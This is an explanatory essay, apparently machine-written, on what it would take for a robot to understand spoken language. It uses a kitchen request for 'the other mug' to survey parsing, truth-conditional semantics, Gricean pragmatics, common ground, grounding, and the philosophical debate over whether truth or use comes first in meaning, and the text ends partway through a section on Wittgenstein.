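# What it would take for a robot to understand spoken language

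## What is being asked, and the terms needed to ask it

Language understanding in robots is the ability of a machine with a body to take in what people say and respond to what they mean. Roboticists, linguists, psychologists and philosophers all study it. The first conversational robots appeared in the early 1990s. *A Review of Verbal and Non-Verbal Human-Robot Interactive Communication* (Mavridis, 2014) describes them as limited to a small set of fixed commands and stock replies. Neural networks now turn camera images and an ordinary sentence into movements, so a person can ask for things in words that no engineer foresaw. Researchers disagree about whether such a machine understands the words or merely responds to them well. Many think that understanding requires the robot to share a situation with the speaker and to connect words to things in the world. This disagreement rests on an older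 one among philosophers, over whether truth or use comes first in explaining what words mean.

### One request

Suppose a woman is sitting at a kitchen table with a white mug in front of her, and there is a blue one by the sink. She says to her robot, "Could you bring me the other mug?"

The robot has to pick the words out of the sound, perhaps over a running tap. It then has to parse them, which means working out their syntax, or how they combine into phrases and sentences. From the syntax, the robot can tell that "the other mug" is one unit, the thing to bring, and that "me" is the person who gets it. Tellex, Gopalan and colleagues (2020), in *Robots That Use Language*, note that engineers often train parsing programs on text such as newspaper articles. These ready-made parsers do worse on instructions to robots, because people giving them mostly use commands and talk about where things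 are.

The parse yields a literal meaning. Semantics is the study of what words and sentences mean as types, apart from any one occasion of use. Many robot systems write such meanings in logic. For "red block", Tellex and colleagues give λx. block(x) ∧ red(x), a test that an object passes if it is a block and it is red. "Other mug" would be λx. mug(x) ∧ x ≠ m, where m is a mug already under discussion, though the sentence doesn't specify which one. "The" adds the condition that exactly one object under discussion passes the test. The whole sentence is a question about whether the hearer is able to bring the speaker that object. Questions are not true or false, but their answers are. The truth conditions of "You can bring me the other mug", meaning how the world must be for that sentence to be true, are that the hearer has this ability.

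The rest belongs to pragmatics, the study of what people do and convey by using words on particular occasions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pragmatics* (2006) divides the field into a near side and a far side of what the speaker literally says. The near side covers the facts a hearer needs to work out what was literally said, such as who "you" and "me" are and which mug is m. The white mug on the table is the obvious candidate for m, so the blue one is the other. If there were two more mugs on the rack, the phrase would no longer pick out one mug, and a sensible hearer would ask which one she meant. The far side covers what the speaker does by saying those words. Here the woman is requesting the mug, so a "yes" alone would be no use to her.

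A speech act is what someone does in saying something, such as asserting, asking, ordering or promising. J. L. Austin, the philosopher who founded speech act theory, separated three acts in a single utterance. In the kitchen example, these are saying words with a certain sense and reference (the locutionary act), requesting the mug (the illocutionary act) and getting the robot to move (the perlocutionary act). Most writers use "speech act" to mean the illocutionary act, and the form of a sentence is a poor guide to it. Levinson observes in *Natural Forms of Purposeful Interaction among Humans* that "Can we lift this?" may ask permission to remove something, offer help with a suitcase or enquire about a weight. Similarly, the mug sentence could be a real question about reach if the robot had just been fitted with a new arm. Levinson and Toni (2019) write in *Key Issues and Future Directions*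 that speakers rarely encode the main point of an utterance directly, and hearers infer it from context. The hearer has to recover a communicative intention, which is a speaker's intention to affect a hearer partly through the hearer's recognising that intention.

Then the robot has to act on a plan that the words leave mostly unstated. Tellex and colleagues point out that the robot should lift a cup of water without spilling it, though the person who asked for it probably didn't say so. Finally, the robot has to find out whether this was the mug she wanted. She may thank it, or she may say "no, the one with the chipped handle". The second reply starts a repair, which means spotting and fixing a misunderstanding during a conversation.

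### Where handling speech stops

The psychologist Herbert Clark arranged these steps as a ladder of four actions that speaker and hearer perform together. Benotti and Blackburn (2021), in *A recipe for annotating grounded clarifications*, pair each rung with the kind of question a hearer asks when something goes wrong there. For the mug the pairs look like this:

| Rung | What the woman does | What the robot does | What it might ask if that fails |
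|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Makes sounds for the robot to notice | Attends to her | "Are you talking to me?" |
| 2 | Presents words | Hears which words they are | "The other what?" |
| 3 | Means something by them | Recognises what she means | "The blue one or the green one?" |
| 4 | Proposes that the robot fetch the mug | Takes up the proposal | "Shall I move the plates to reach it?" |

Nobody can complete a rung without completing those below it, so evidence that someone has completed one rung is also evidence that they have completed the lower ones. If the robot brings the blue mug, the woman has good reason to think that it attended, heard and recognised what she meant. Repeating her words would show much less. Benotti and Blackburn imagine a man who hears the Spanish for "sit down" and repeats it perfectly without knowing any Spanish. Even if he happened to sit down, they add, he would not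 be doing so because he had been asked. Bringing the blue mug is not conclusive either, because a robot that always fetches whichever mug is not on the table would bring it whatever the woman said.

A listener can also understand a request without carrying it out. Clark's 1996 book *Using Language* contains an interview in which an academic asks a prospective student what modern poets she has been reading. In a passage that the blog post *Informationalized conversation* quotes, Clark remarks that the student could refuse to answer even though she had understood. Similarly, a robot that replies "That one's dirty, shall I wash it?" may have understood the request perfectly well, although it has not fetched anything.

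A system can transcribe a request, parse it and produce a fluent reply while handling only the forms of the language. Schlangen (2023), in *What A Situated Language-Using Agent Must be Able to Do*, holds that a language user must also connect well-formed strings systematically to the communicative intentions they express. The same issue arises when the robot speaks. It can easily synthesise "Sure, I'll get it", but on John Searle's analysis, a promise also requires that the speaker intend to do the thing, and it places the speaker under an obligation to do it. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) describes a more demanding standard, linguistic agency, in which the consequences of what an agent says shape the agent itself. It distinguishes this from both competence with linguistic forms and the use of those forms in a task.

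Researchers disagree about where the mere handling of forms ends and understanding begins. Some would place that point at grasping the literal meaning, some at connecting the words to the actual mug, and some at recognizing what the woman wants.

### Common ground

"The other mug" works because speaker and hearer have common ground, which Clark (2025), in *Common Ground*, defines as the knowledge, beliefs, perceptions and assumptions that a set of people believe they share. Stalnaker (2002) traces the term to lectures by the philosopher Paul Grice. Two people can have the same information without it being common ground. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024), Betty emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow and then sends Barney the same message separately. Both men know, but neither knows that the other does. If she had written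 to both in one email, her visit would have been common ground between them. Similarly, if the robot has noticed the blue mug through a camera that the woman has forgotten about, both of them know about the mug, but it is not common ground.

One way to make this exact is to say that both parties know p, both know that both know p, and so on without end. Clark objects that no mind could work this way: for two people the first four lines alone expand into 30 separate propositions. The philosopher David Lewis offered a finite version in 1969. A proposition p is common ground for a group if there is some basis b such that

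- each member has information that b holds;
- b indicates to each member that every member has information that b holds;
- b indicates to each member that p.

In the kitchen, b could be the event of the robot setting down the white mug while the woman watches, and p could be the proposition that she already has the white mug. That event gives m its value.

Clark also separates communal common ground, which people have by belonging to the same community, from personal common ground, which they build through shared experiences. Understanding "mug" takes communal common ground, since English speakers assume that other English speakers know the word, while understanding "the other" takes personal common ground, in this case the morning's events. Clark thinks chatbots are weak on personal common ground because they lack biographical memories. A household robot that remembers what it put on the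 table ten minutes ago is somewhat better equipped.

### Two things called grounding

Researchers use "grounding" in two senses. *Grounding 'Grounding' in NLP* (2021) finds that language technologists mean linking concepts to a context, such as images or a database, while cognitive scientists mean building shared information, or common ground, between people in conversation.

Word-world grounding is the connection between a word or internal state and the things it is about. A robot needs to get from "mug" to a pattern in its camera image, and from there to a grasp. Mavridis wants the connection to run both ways, so that seeing a mug activates the robot's symbol for one and hearing "mug" creates an expectation about what the camera will show. He calls having only the route from seeing to symbol "half grounding". *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) distinguishes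 five senses of "grounding" and warns that linking a word to a stored sensory image is not enough, because this connects one internal item to another without explaining what connects the image to real mugs. The paper also treats grounding and understanding as separate topics, and suggests that word-world grounding may be a crucial step towards understanding but is probably not sufficient for it.

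People reach common ground together, turn by turn. In a recorded exchange that Clark reproduces, Roger stumbles as he asks Nina whether she and her husband have a car. She checks by asking "Have a car?" and, once he says yes, she treats the question as understood and answers it. People do this until they understand one another well enough for their current purpose. If the purpose is to get a mug, a rough understanding is enough. Robot designers have adopted this idea. *A Multi-Level Multimodal Dialogue System for Humanoid Robots* (2026) treats an exchange of information as complete only when both parties agree that the receiver has understood.

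A robot can connect words to the world without establishing common ground with the person it is talking to, and the reverse is also possible. Mavridis describes a turquoise object on a table between a person and a robot. The person asks for the blue object, and the robot, whose colour classifier labels turquoise as green, replies that no such object exists. It gives the same reply when the person asks again. The robot's "blue" is tied to a slightly different range of colours from the person's. A human listener would have guessed this and temporarily widened "blue" to include turquoise. Coelho Mollo and Millière make the general point that the same words may connect to the world differently for different speakers, so people have to work out a common way of connecting them. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Shaikh and colleagues that large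 language models, programs that learn to produce text from very large amounts of it, tend to presume common ground where people would build it. If asked for a mug with three in view, such a system would probably pick one without asking which was meant.

### Embodied and situated

A robot that fetches mugs needs a body, but a robot can have a body without being situated. In *New Approaches to Robotics*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks calls robots embodied if they have bodies and experience the world directly, with their actions immediately affecting what they sense. He calls them situated if they deal with the here and now of their environment rather than with abstract descriptions. An airline reservation system is situated, because its responses vary as its database changes, but it has no body. An industrial spray-painting robot has a body and corrects for gravity, but it goes through a fixed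 series of movements without perceiving the shape in front of it. A kitchen arm that always swung to the same hook would have the same limitation. It would bring the mug on most days but miss it whenever someone had moved it.

To be situated in the way that matters to speech, a listener must sense and act on an environment that it shares with the speaker, a requirement that Brooks's definition leaves out. *Towards an Indexical Model of Situated Language Comprehension for Cognitive Agents* (2016) describes the benefit as shared perceptions, goals and knowledge that both parties can draw on. Schlangen notes that this assumes they mostly make the same sense of the scene. The assumption is fairly safe between people, but Levinson reports that a machine may not know what stands out to a person because its perceptual system is different. Language can also be grounded without being situated in this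 sense, since a program that sorts photographs might connect "mug" with mugs quite reliably without ever being in a kitchen with anyone. Usage is loose here too, and Tellex and colleagues treat "situated language" and "grounded language" as synonyms.

### Which comes first

On the semantics-first view, sentences already have meanings, usually their truth conditions, and those meanings explain how people can use them. The woman can ask for a mug with a sentence about ability because her hearer knows what the sentence means and can work out from that what she wants.

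On the pragmatics-first view, words get their meaning from how people use them, whether that use is a matter of speakers' intentions or of social norms. "Mug", for example, means what it does because people ask for mugs, offer them and correct one another about them.

Both sides can accept every step of the kitchen episode, but they disagree about which steps explain the others, and so about what a robot would have to get right first.

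### Kinds of evidence

Philosophical arguments and thought experiments can clarify what someone is committed to when they say a robot understands, but they cannot show what happens inside a particular robot. A mathematical model of speakers and listeners shows that certain assumptions are enough to produce a pattern of talk, though different assumptions may produce it too. Experiments with adults, infants and apes can separate abilities that usually occur together. Because these subjects all have living bodies and social histories, the results apply only loosely to machines.

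A working robot proves that its design can do a task at least once. Brooks complained that robotics and artificial intelligence advanced largely through demonstrations without control experiments, and *Spoken Language Interaction with Robots* (Marge, Espy-Wilson and Ward, 2020) warns that success in a demonstration poorly predicts success in deployment. An instruction intervention supplies a control by changing the words and keeping the scene fixed. If the robot then moves differently, the words made a difference, though a learned association between phrases and movements could explain that. Recordings of conversation show how misunderstandings arise and how people fix them. They can also make the robot seem more capable than it is, because people readily adapt to partners with limited abilities, as Levinson points out, and may be mostly responsible for a smooth exchange.

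Experimenters must also decide what to score before they run a test. If they count delivered mugs, they are measuring uptake, and will mark down a robot that stopped to ask whether it should wash the mug first. A robot could pass a test that checks only whether it picked out the right mug without recognizing that it had received a request. Researchers who disagree about where understanding begins can therefore accept the same result and still disagree about whether the robot understood.

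## Philosophical arguments for starting from truth conditions

The philosopher Peter Strawson gave his inaugural lecture at Oxford, "Meaning and Truth", on 5 November 1969. He described a "Homeric struggle" between two schools over what makes words meaningful. Theorists of formal semantics held the semantics-first view, while theorists of communication-intention explained meaning by what speakers intend. Strawson, as quoted in the University of Pennsylvania's *A philosophical perspective*, placed Gottlob Frege, Noam Chomsky and the early Wittgenstein in the first school, and Paul Grice, J. L. Austin and the later Wittgenstein in the second.

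Theorists of formal semantics hold that a language is a system of rules that fix the meaning of every sentence, and that the rules fix a declarative sentence's meaning by fixing its truth conditions. In their view, people use the rules to communicate, but this is incidental, and someone could in principle understand English perfectly without ever having thought of communicating. Theorists of communication-intention replied that nobody can explain what meaning is without mentioning speakers' intentions towards an audience, an idea Grice had developed in 1957.

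Strawson sided with those who explain meaning by speakers' intentions to communicate. He accepted that to know what a declarative sentence means is to know when someone who utters it says something true. But "says something true" also needs explaining, and he thought the explanation had to mention belief. On his account, a person says something true if things are as anyone who believed what was said would take them to be. He added that it would be perverse to treat speech as essentially the expression of beliefs and only accidentally a way of passing them on. "As theorists," he concluded, "we know nothing of human language unless we understand human speech."

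Rumfitt, in *Meaning and Speech Acts*, argues that this was too quick. He reconstructs Strawson as holding that to tell someone that p, a speaker must intend the hearer to believe that the speaker believes p. Rumfitt's counterexample is a suspect under interrogation after the Birmingham pub bombings of 1974. Two of the six men the police arrested had tested positive for explosives (they had in fact been handling laminated playing cards), and the police thought the test conclusive. A suspect who told the police he had played no part could see no chance of their believing him sincere, so he could hardly have intended them to, but he still told them. Rumfitt concludes that to tell someone that p is to offer them one's assurance that p is true, which they can refuse.

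A speaker who wants to tell somebody something has to rely on sentences that already have truth conditions. Suppose Rumfitt wants to tell his friend Kurt, who speaks only German, that dogs bark. If he said the German for "Dogs bark and England will win the next World Cup", Kurt could complain if England lost. He needs a sentence that Kurt will take to be true if and only if dogs bark, such as "Hunde bellen". Rumfitt traces the truth conditions of such sentences to the rules of the language and the context, without appealing to anyone's beliefs. He thinks a theory of meaning must also show how those rules help people perform speech acts, so he doesn't side entirely with formal semantics. The example also leaves open where the rules come from. Rumfitt says that telling depends on a general practice of treating speakers as vouching for the declarative sentences they utter, and a pragmatics-first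 philosopher would say that this practice gave "Hunde bellen" its truth condition.

In *Language without communication intention*, Strawson's son, Galen Strawson (2018), goes further against his father's side. He argues that a language could exist and flourish in a community whose members had no communicative intentions at all, though he agrees that an account of meaning must include psychological notions of some kind.

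### Building a truth condition

Frege, a German mathematician, designed an artificial language for logic and arithmetic, and his account of what its expressions mean became a model for later semantics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004), in this account a name refers to an object and a predicate refers to a function that takes objects and returns a truth value. For example, the function for "conquered" returns "true" for Caesar and Gaul and "false" for Cicero and Gaul.

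A sentence's meaning must include more than its truth value, since "Caesar conquered Gaul" and "Cicero is Cicero" are both true but only the first is informative. Frege therefore held that each sentence also has a sense, which is the thought it expresses. Rudolf Carnap later worked with functions from possible situations to truth values. Such a function gives "true" for the situations where the sentence would be true and "false" for the rest, which makes it a good mathematical representation of a truth condition.

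In 1970 the logician Richard Montague extended this approach to ordinary language. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, he held that ordinary languages do not differ in any theoretically important way from the artificial ones that logicians build. Donald Davidson had reached a similar position in a different way in *Truth and meaning* (1967), where he proposed to base a theory of meaning on the kind of theory of truth that Alfred Tarski had constructed for formal languages. According to Heck's *Meaning and Truth-Conditions*, this appealed to Davidson because he wanted to know how the meaning of a sentence depends on its parts, and Tarski had already shown how to build truth theories with that structure. Such a theory starts from axioms about words and ends in theorems such as "'Hunde bellen' is true if and only if dogs bark".

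A short sentence shows how this works. "The robot holds a mug" has the structure [[the robot] [holds [a mug]]]. In the notation introduced earlier, λx marks a test on an object x, and ∃y means "there is at least one y such that". The words need these entries:

| Word | Meaning |
|---|---|
| robot | λx. robot(x), a test that robots pass |
| mug | λx. mug(x), a test that mugs pass |
| holds | λy. λx. holds(x, y), which takes a thing y and returns the test of holding y |
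| the | takes a test and returns the one object under discussion that passes it |
| a | λP. λR. λx. ∃y (P(y) ∧ R(y)(x)), which takes a noun's test P and then a verb's meaning R |

Only one rule for combining meanings is needed. Whenever two phrases join, the meaning of one is a function, and the rule applies that function to the meaning of the other.

1. Apply "a" to "mug". The result is λR. λx. ∃y (mug(y) ∧ R(y)(x)), which is still waiting for a verb.
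2. Apply that to "holds". The result is λx. ∃y (mug(y) ∧ holds(x, y)), a test that anything passes if it holds at least one mug.
3. Apply "the" to "robot". If exactly one robot is under discussion, the result is that robot, r.
4. Apply the test from step 2 to r. The result is ∃y (mug(y) ∧ holds(r, y)).

The sentence is true if and only if there is at least one mug that r holds. The same words and the same rule give "The mug holds a robot" quite a different condition, because the structure is different. Montague stated the requirement in general form:

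m(F(e₁, …, eₖ)) = G(m(e₁), …, m(eₖ))

Here m assigns meanings to expressions, and F is a rule of syntax that joins the expressions e₁ through eₖ. Each such F must have a corresponding operation G that produces the meaning of the whole from the meanings of the parts. In the mug sentence, F joins two phrases and G applies the meaning of one to the meaning of the other.

The entry for "a" above works only when the phrase it begins is the object of a verb, so "A robot holds the mug" needs a second entry or a different approach. Some semanticists give words more complicated meanings. Others suppose that sentences have a hidden structure in which phrases such as "a mug" occupy a different position. Both groups want to explain why "A robot washed every mug" can mean either that a single robot washed all the mugs or that each mug was washed by some robot, not necessarily the same one.

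Truth conditions also may not amount to meanings. "'Snow is white' is true if and only if grass is green" is correct, since both halves are true, but nobody would learn from it what "snow is white" means. Davidson answered that words recur, so a reasonably simple theory with that theorem would be wrong about other sentences containing the same words, such as "That is snow" said while pointing at a snowdrift. Ludwig (2011), in *Donald Davidson*, still describes the proposal as controversial.

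### The argument from new sentences

"Put the chipped mug behind the toaster before the twins wake up" is probably a new sentence to anyone who reads it, but no English speaker has trouble with it. By contrast, someone who has never met the word "lugubrious" needs to have it explained. Frege thought people could understand new sentences because they could build the sense of the whole from parts corresponding to the words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the argument in three steps: the sentence has parts that go together according to rules, speakers know the rules and what the parts mean, and anyone who knows both can understand the whole. The last step needs explaining, and the proposed explanation is compositionality, the principle that the structure of an expression and the meanings of its parts determine what it means.

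People can understand far more sentences than anyone could have memorised, so the argument doesn't need the claim, sometimes added, that a language contains infinitely many sentences. Speakers can also recombine what they know. Someone who understands "the dog is asleep" and "the cat is awake" will generally understand "the dog is awake". This has its limits, since it isn't obvious that a person who understands "within an hour" and "without a watch" thereby understands "within a watch".

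Since the argument is an inference to the best explanation, a better explanation would defeat it. The philosopher Stephen Schiffer suggested that hearers might work out what a sentence means from the words themselves as well as their meanings. If so, people could understand new sentences even if compositionality failed. Large language models handle new sentences very well, and if they do it without composing meanings, then competence with new sentences doesn't require composition. But the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports some evidence that these models learn partly compositional analyses just from training on text. Construction grammarians, who think speakers store many half-fixed patterns such as "X takes Y for granted", doubt that composition is the normal case. Even an idiom can be partly flexible, as in "pull legal strings".

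A use theorist can accept composition and still deny that truth conditions come first. Paul Horwich (1997) considered the view that the meaning of a sentence is just its syntactic tree with the meanings of the words attached at the tips. On that view, word meanings and structure determine the meaning of the sentence whatever word meanings turn out to be, and they could be facts about how people use the words. If so, a hearer who knows how people use "mug", "chipped" and "behind" has what they need to understand the new sentence.

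Some philosophers think use creates a harder problem for building sentence meanings from word meanings. People ask, assert and order with whole sentences, so if meaning comes from use, sentences seem to get their meanings before words do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two replies. First, referring is also a speech act, and people do it with words. Second, people can assert things with a single word, as when someone opens a cupboard for a guest and says "Mugs".

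Horwich's reply suggests that our ability to understand new sentences is evidence for composition but doesn't settle whether meaning should be explained by truth or use. Formal semanticists also argue from the inferences people draw, such as from "The robot holds a red mug" to "The robot holds a mug". Truth conditions explain this inference because any situation that makes the first sentence true also makes the second true. A syntax tree with a use assigned to each word doesn't explain it without a further account of how those uses support inferences.

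### From what is said to what is meant

The same sentence can have different truth conditions depending on who says it and when. If the woman in the kitchen says "I am holding your mug now" to the robot at eight o'clock, her words are true if she is holding the robot's mug at eight. If the robot says the same words to her at nine, they are true if it is holding her mug at nine. Formal semanticists therefore distinguish standing meaning, which every competent speaker knows, from meaning on a particular occasion. The standing meaning of "I" is a rule that picks out whoever is speaking, and that of "now" is a rule that picks out the time of speaking. The sentence's standing meaning is then a function from contexts to truth conditions.

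"You" refers to someone the speaker is addressing, but if there are two robots in the kitchen, the speaker's intentions determine which one she means, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on pragmatics. Her intentions therefore affect even what she literally says, although on this view they only supply the value that the rule for "you" requires.

Grice's "Logic and Conversation", given as lectures at Harvard in 1967, explains how people get from what a speaker says to what the speaker means. McNally gives an example in *Semantics and Pragmatics*. A speaker who says "I will be finished studying by 5pm" gives a time when asked when they will finish, but suggests that a book will be free after five when asked "When can I borrow your Biology book?" The sentence's literal meaning is the same both times. Grice called such a suggestion an implicature.

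Grice thought hearers work out implicatures by assuming that speakers cooperate. Cooperative speakers give as much information as the conversation needs and no more, say what they believe and have evidence for, stay relevant, and speak clearly. When a remark seems to break one of these maxims, the hearer looks for something the speaker could have in mind that would make the remark cooperative.

Suppose the woman says "Can you reach the mug?" and the robot took that same mug down from its shelf ten minutes ago while she watched. It could reason as follows:

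1. She has asked whether I am able to reach the mug.
2. She knows that I am, so the answer would tell her nothing, and as a plain question the remark seems pointless.
3. I have no reason to think that she has stopped cooperating.
4. The question would have a point if she wanted the mug, because I can pass it to her only if I can reach it.
5. She knows that I can work this out, and she has done nothing to stop me.
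6. So she is asking me to pass her the mug.

Step 4 depends on the literal meaning of the question, which is about reach. Grice also held that a speaker can cancel an implicature, as she could by saying, "Can you reach the mug? Leave it there, I'm only checking your new arm." A technician working through a checklist wouldn't need to add the second sentence.

Another of Grice's tests gives less support to the idea that "Can you reach the mug?" works as a request by implicature. Grice expected an implicature to survive a change of wording as long as the new words say the same thing. "Are you able to reach the mug?" asks much the same question, but it sounds far less like a request. Perhaps English speakers have a convention of making requests with "can you". Devitt, in *Overlooking Conventions* (2021), argues that many meanings that philosophers attribute to pragmatic inference are conventional,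 and so belong to semantics. If people regularly use an expression to mean a certain thing, he takes that as evidence of a convention. He doesn't discuss speech acts, but he points out that Ernie Lepore and Matthew Stone make a similar argument about them.

The two explanations would lead to different robots. A robot that had learned only the convention would hand the technician the mug in the middle of the arm test. One that relied only on Grice's reasoning would have to repeat that reasoning every time, and would need to know a lot about what the woman knows. A person probably uses the convention most of the time and reasons when something doesn't fit.

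### When the words don't settle what is true

So far, context has only filled gaps that words such as "I" plainly leave. Some philosophers think such gaps are everywhere. McNally compares "The dress was red" with "The child's nose was red", which need different shades of red in different places. Charles Travis concluded from such cases that nobody can assign consistent truth conditions to sentences. Suppose a woman has a white mug covered in washable red paint. "The mug is red" seems true if she is laying a table all in red, and false if she is sorting her pottery by glaze. The mug and the meaning of "red" are the same in both cases, so the meaning of the sentence doesn't determine the conditions under which it is true.

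Robyn Carston and François Recanati also hold that literal meaning usually underdetermines what a speaker says. "Every mug is dirty" is normally about the mugs in one kitchen, though no word in it mentions a kitchen. "The robot is ready" leaves out what the robot is ready for. On their view, pragmatic reasoning helps determine the truth conditions, before the hearer works out any implicature. This is a serious difficulty for the semantics-first view, because Grice's hearer starts from what the speaker said, and working that out already seems to require reasoning about the speaker.

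Emma Borg replies that sentences do have literal truth conditions, but that these specify very little. "The mug is red" is true if the mug is red, and the listener then infers which shade is meant and which part of the mug must be red. This keeps semantics separate from speakers' purposes, but the literal meaning is often not what the speaker wanted to say. Taken literally, "Every mug is dirty" is false if there is one clean mug anywhere in the world, and a robot that worked out only this meaning would not know which mugs to wash.

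McNally describes an intermediate view, on which "red" has a slot for a shade or a part, and context fills it much as it does for "I". The sentence has a truth condition only once its slots are filled. This view fits the derivation above quite well, but semanticists must then say which words have slots and how many.

Devitt thinks the language supplies much more than his opponents allow. "Holds" means one thing in "The robot holds a mug" and another in "The mug holds half a litre", but both are established meanings, and a hearer only has to choose between them. He treats "the" in a similar way. When the woman says "the mug" in a kitchen with nine mugs, the entry in the derivation returns nothing, because nine objects pass the test. Devitt thinks there is also a convention of using such phrases to refer to a particular object that the speaker has in mind. The weak point is his evidence, because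 hearers who reason alike about similar cases would also produce regular patterns of use, so a regularity doesn't by itself show that there is a convention. He also says conventions create linguistic meanings, but anyone who accepts this still has to explain how people come to have the conventions.

Another response is to look for complete, structured content in thought. The linguists Uli Sauerland and Artemis Alexiadou propose that a speaker first forms a structured thought and then compresses it into words. If they are right, we should expect sentences to leave things out. The hearer has to recover a thought fuller than the sentence, so both speaker and hearer must be able to have such thoughts before they can use words to communicate.

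### What the robot has to do

A semantics-first robot would need entries for its words, rules for combining them, and a way to work out what "you" and "now" refer to. It would also need to compare a truth condition with the situation in front of it. When given an order, it could treat the truth condition as a goal. If told "Hold a mug", it would try to bring about a situation in which ∃y (mug(y) ∧ holds(r, y)) is true.

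Storing the condition wouldn't be enough. Rumfitt points out that Kurt could know that "Hunde bellen" is true if and only if dogs bark and still fail to draw the conclusion when somebody says it. He therefore treats knowledge of truth conditions as a disposition to make four inferences, which brings him close to philosophers such as Robert Brandom, who explain meaning through inference. For "There is a mug by the sink", the robot would have to do the following:

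- when it accepts the sentence as true, expect a mug by the sink;
- when it finds a mug there, count the sentence as true;
- when it finds that there is no mug there, count the sentence as false;
- when it learns that the sentence is false, stop expecting a mug there.

An engineer could test for all of these by moving mugs and changing what people tell the robot. A robot that passed would be using the sentence as a description of the kitchen, not just producing a fitting reply.

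None of this explains what makes "mug" a word for mugs. The entry λx. mug(x) uses the word "mug" again, and every step of the derivation works just as well for "The blick daxes a wug", which is true if and only if there is at least one wug that the blick daxes. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a compositional analysis stipulates the meanings of its basic words. A person who reads λx. mug(x) already knows what mugs are, but a machine can only consult more symbols. Stevan Harnad gave the name "symbol grounding problem" to the question of how any of those symbols could come to be about mugs.

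## Philosophical arguments for starting from use

The noise "mug" could have meant anything or nothing. Brandom (2000) makes this point about "horse" in *Pragmatics and Pragmatisms*, and argues that if a semanticist pairs a sentence with a truth condition, someone has to explain what about people's use of the sentence gives it that condition and not a slightly different one.

Pragmatics-first philosophers give two accounts of where words get their meaning. One is that it comes from the effects speakers intend to have on their hearers. The other is that it comes from the norms of a shared practice, which settle what counts as using a word correctly whatever the speaker had in mind. The two accounts give different results in poker. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* points out that a player who says "check" when he intended to bet has still checked, because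 the rules determine what saying the word does. Followers of Grice usually reply that such cases belong to the study of institutions and have little to do with communication. Philosophers who start from norms think ordinary conversation is much more like poker than this reply allows.

### Meaning from intentions

Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, began by setting aside the sense of "mean" in which spots mean measles. In that sense, it is contradictory to say "Those spots meant measles, but he hadn't got measles". In a second sense, three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full, even when the conductor has made a mistake. Grice called this second sense, which covers language, non-natural meaning.

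Grice developed his analysis by finding cases that simpler analyses get wrong. Suppose a man leaves someone else's handkerchief at the scene of a murder so that the detective will suspect its owner. He intends to produce a belief, but he hasn't told the detective anything, and the trick works only if the detective doesn't notice his intention. Grice therefore required the speaker to intend the audience to recognise the intention. Herod meets this requirement without telling Salome anything when he presents her with the head of John the Baptist. He openly intends her to believe that John is dead, but the head would convince her whatever she thought he intended. Similarly, a photograph of a man's wife with her lover will convince the man even if he comes across it by accident, whereas a drawing of the same scene will convince him only if he takes it as an attempt to tell him something.

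The full analysis, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, is that a speaker means that p by an utterance if and only if, for some audience, the speaker intends that

- (a) the utterance produce in the audience the belief that p;
- (b) the audience recognise intention (a);
- (c) this recognition be the audience's reason for forming the belief.

The intended effect of a request is an action. The woman in the kitchen intends the robot to bring the other mug, to recognise that she intends this, and to bring it partly for that reason. Grice insisted that the recognition must give the audience a reason to respond and not merely cause the response. He imagined a man who blushes whenever he recognises a special grunt as a sign that someone wants him to blush, and he denied that the grunt would mean anything. A robot whose arm moves whenever its microphone picks up the word "mug"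 is even further from acting for a reason, because it doesn't recognise an intention at all. If the woman knew that it worked like this, on Grice's analysis she could not mean anything to it by "mug", just as she could not mean anything to a kettle by pressing its switch.

In the standard counterexample, an employee is playing bridge against his boss and wants the boss to win. When he gets a good hand, he smiles in a way that is almost, but not quite, like a spontaneous smile of pleasure. He intends the boss to notice that the smile is fake, to work out that the employee wants him to know about the good hand, and to believe for that reason that the hand is good. All three clauses hold. But the employee also intends the boss to think the smile was meant to pass as genuine, so he has hinted at his hand without openly telling the boss anything.

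Peter Strawson proposed a fourth clause to exclude such cases, and Schiffer argued that the analysis would need five. Each added clause can be defeated by a more elaborate deception one level up. Grice preferred to ban hidden intentions. Schiffer required the speaker to aim to make the intention mutual knowledge, which involves the same endless series that Clark objected to as a definition of common ground. Schiffer thought the series harmless because it consists only of conclusions that people could draw if they needed to. Lewis's finite definition would serve much the same purpose.

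The clauses also seem to exclude some clear cases of meaning something. A student who tells an examiner that the Battle of Waterloo was fought in 1815 doesn't intend to give her that belief, because she already has it. Grice amended the first clause so that the student intends the examiner to believe that the student believes it. But Rumfitt's example of a suspect under interrogation is a counterexample to the amended clause too.

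Grice wanted to explain the meanings of sentences in the same way. On his view, "The mug is on the shelf" means what it does because of what people standardly intend to communicate with it. One objection is that a speaker chooses the sentence for the meaning it already has. Griceans reply that her intention determines what she means, while the sentence's established meaning is her best way of getting the hearer to recognise that intention.

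Mark Platts objected that nobody has ever uttered most sentences in a language, so no intentions go with them. A Gricean can answer that the sentences people do utter fix the meanings of words, which then combine into new sentences. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, nobody has yet explained in detail how speakers' intentions could give a single word its meaning.

Grice's account has a further gap that matters more for machines. It explains what words mean by way of beliefs and intentions that are already about mugs and shelves, but not how those beliefs and intentions get their content. In *Conceptual Content and Discursive Practice*, Brandom (2015) calls the excuse that the philosophy of mind will explain this "particularly lame". He thinks a theory of meaning should cover thought as well as talk. Someone building a robot on Grice's plan would have to give it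 beliefs and intentions about mugs before it could mean anything by "mug".

### Meaning from norms

Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) opens by asking the reader to imagine a complete language of four words, "block", "pillar", "slab" and "beam". A builder calls out one of them, and an assistant brings the stone he has learned to bring at that call. A description of which stone the assistant should bring at each call seems to cover everything "slab" means. It doesn't refer to a mental picture of a slab, or to any plan by the builder to have his intention recognised.

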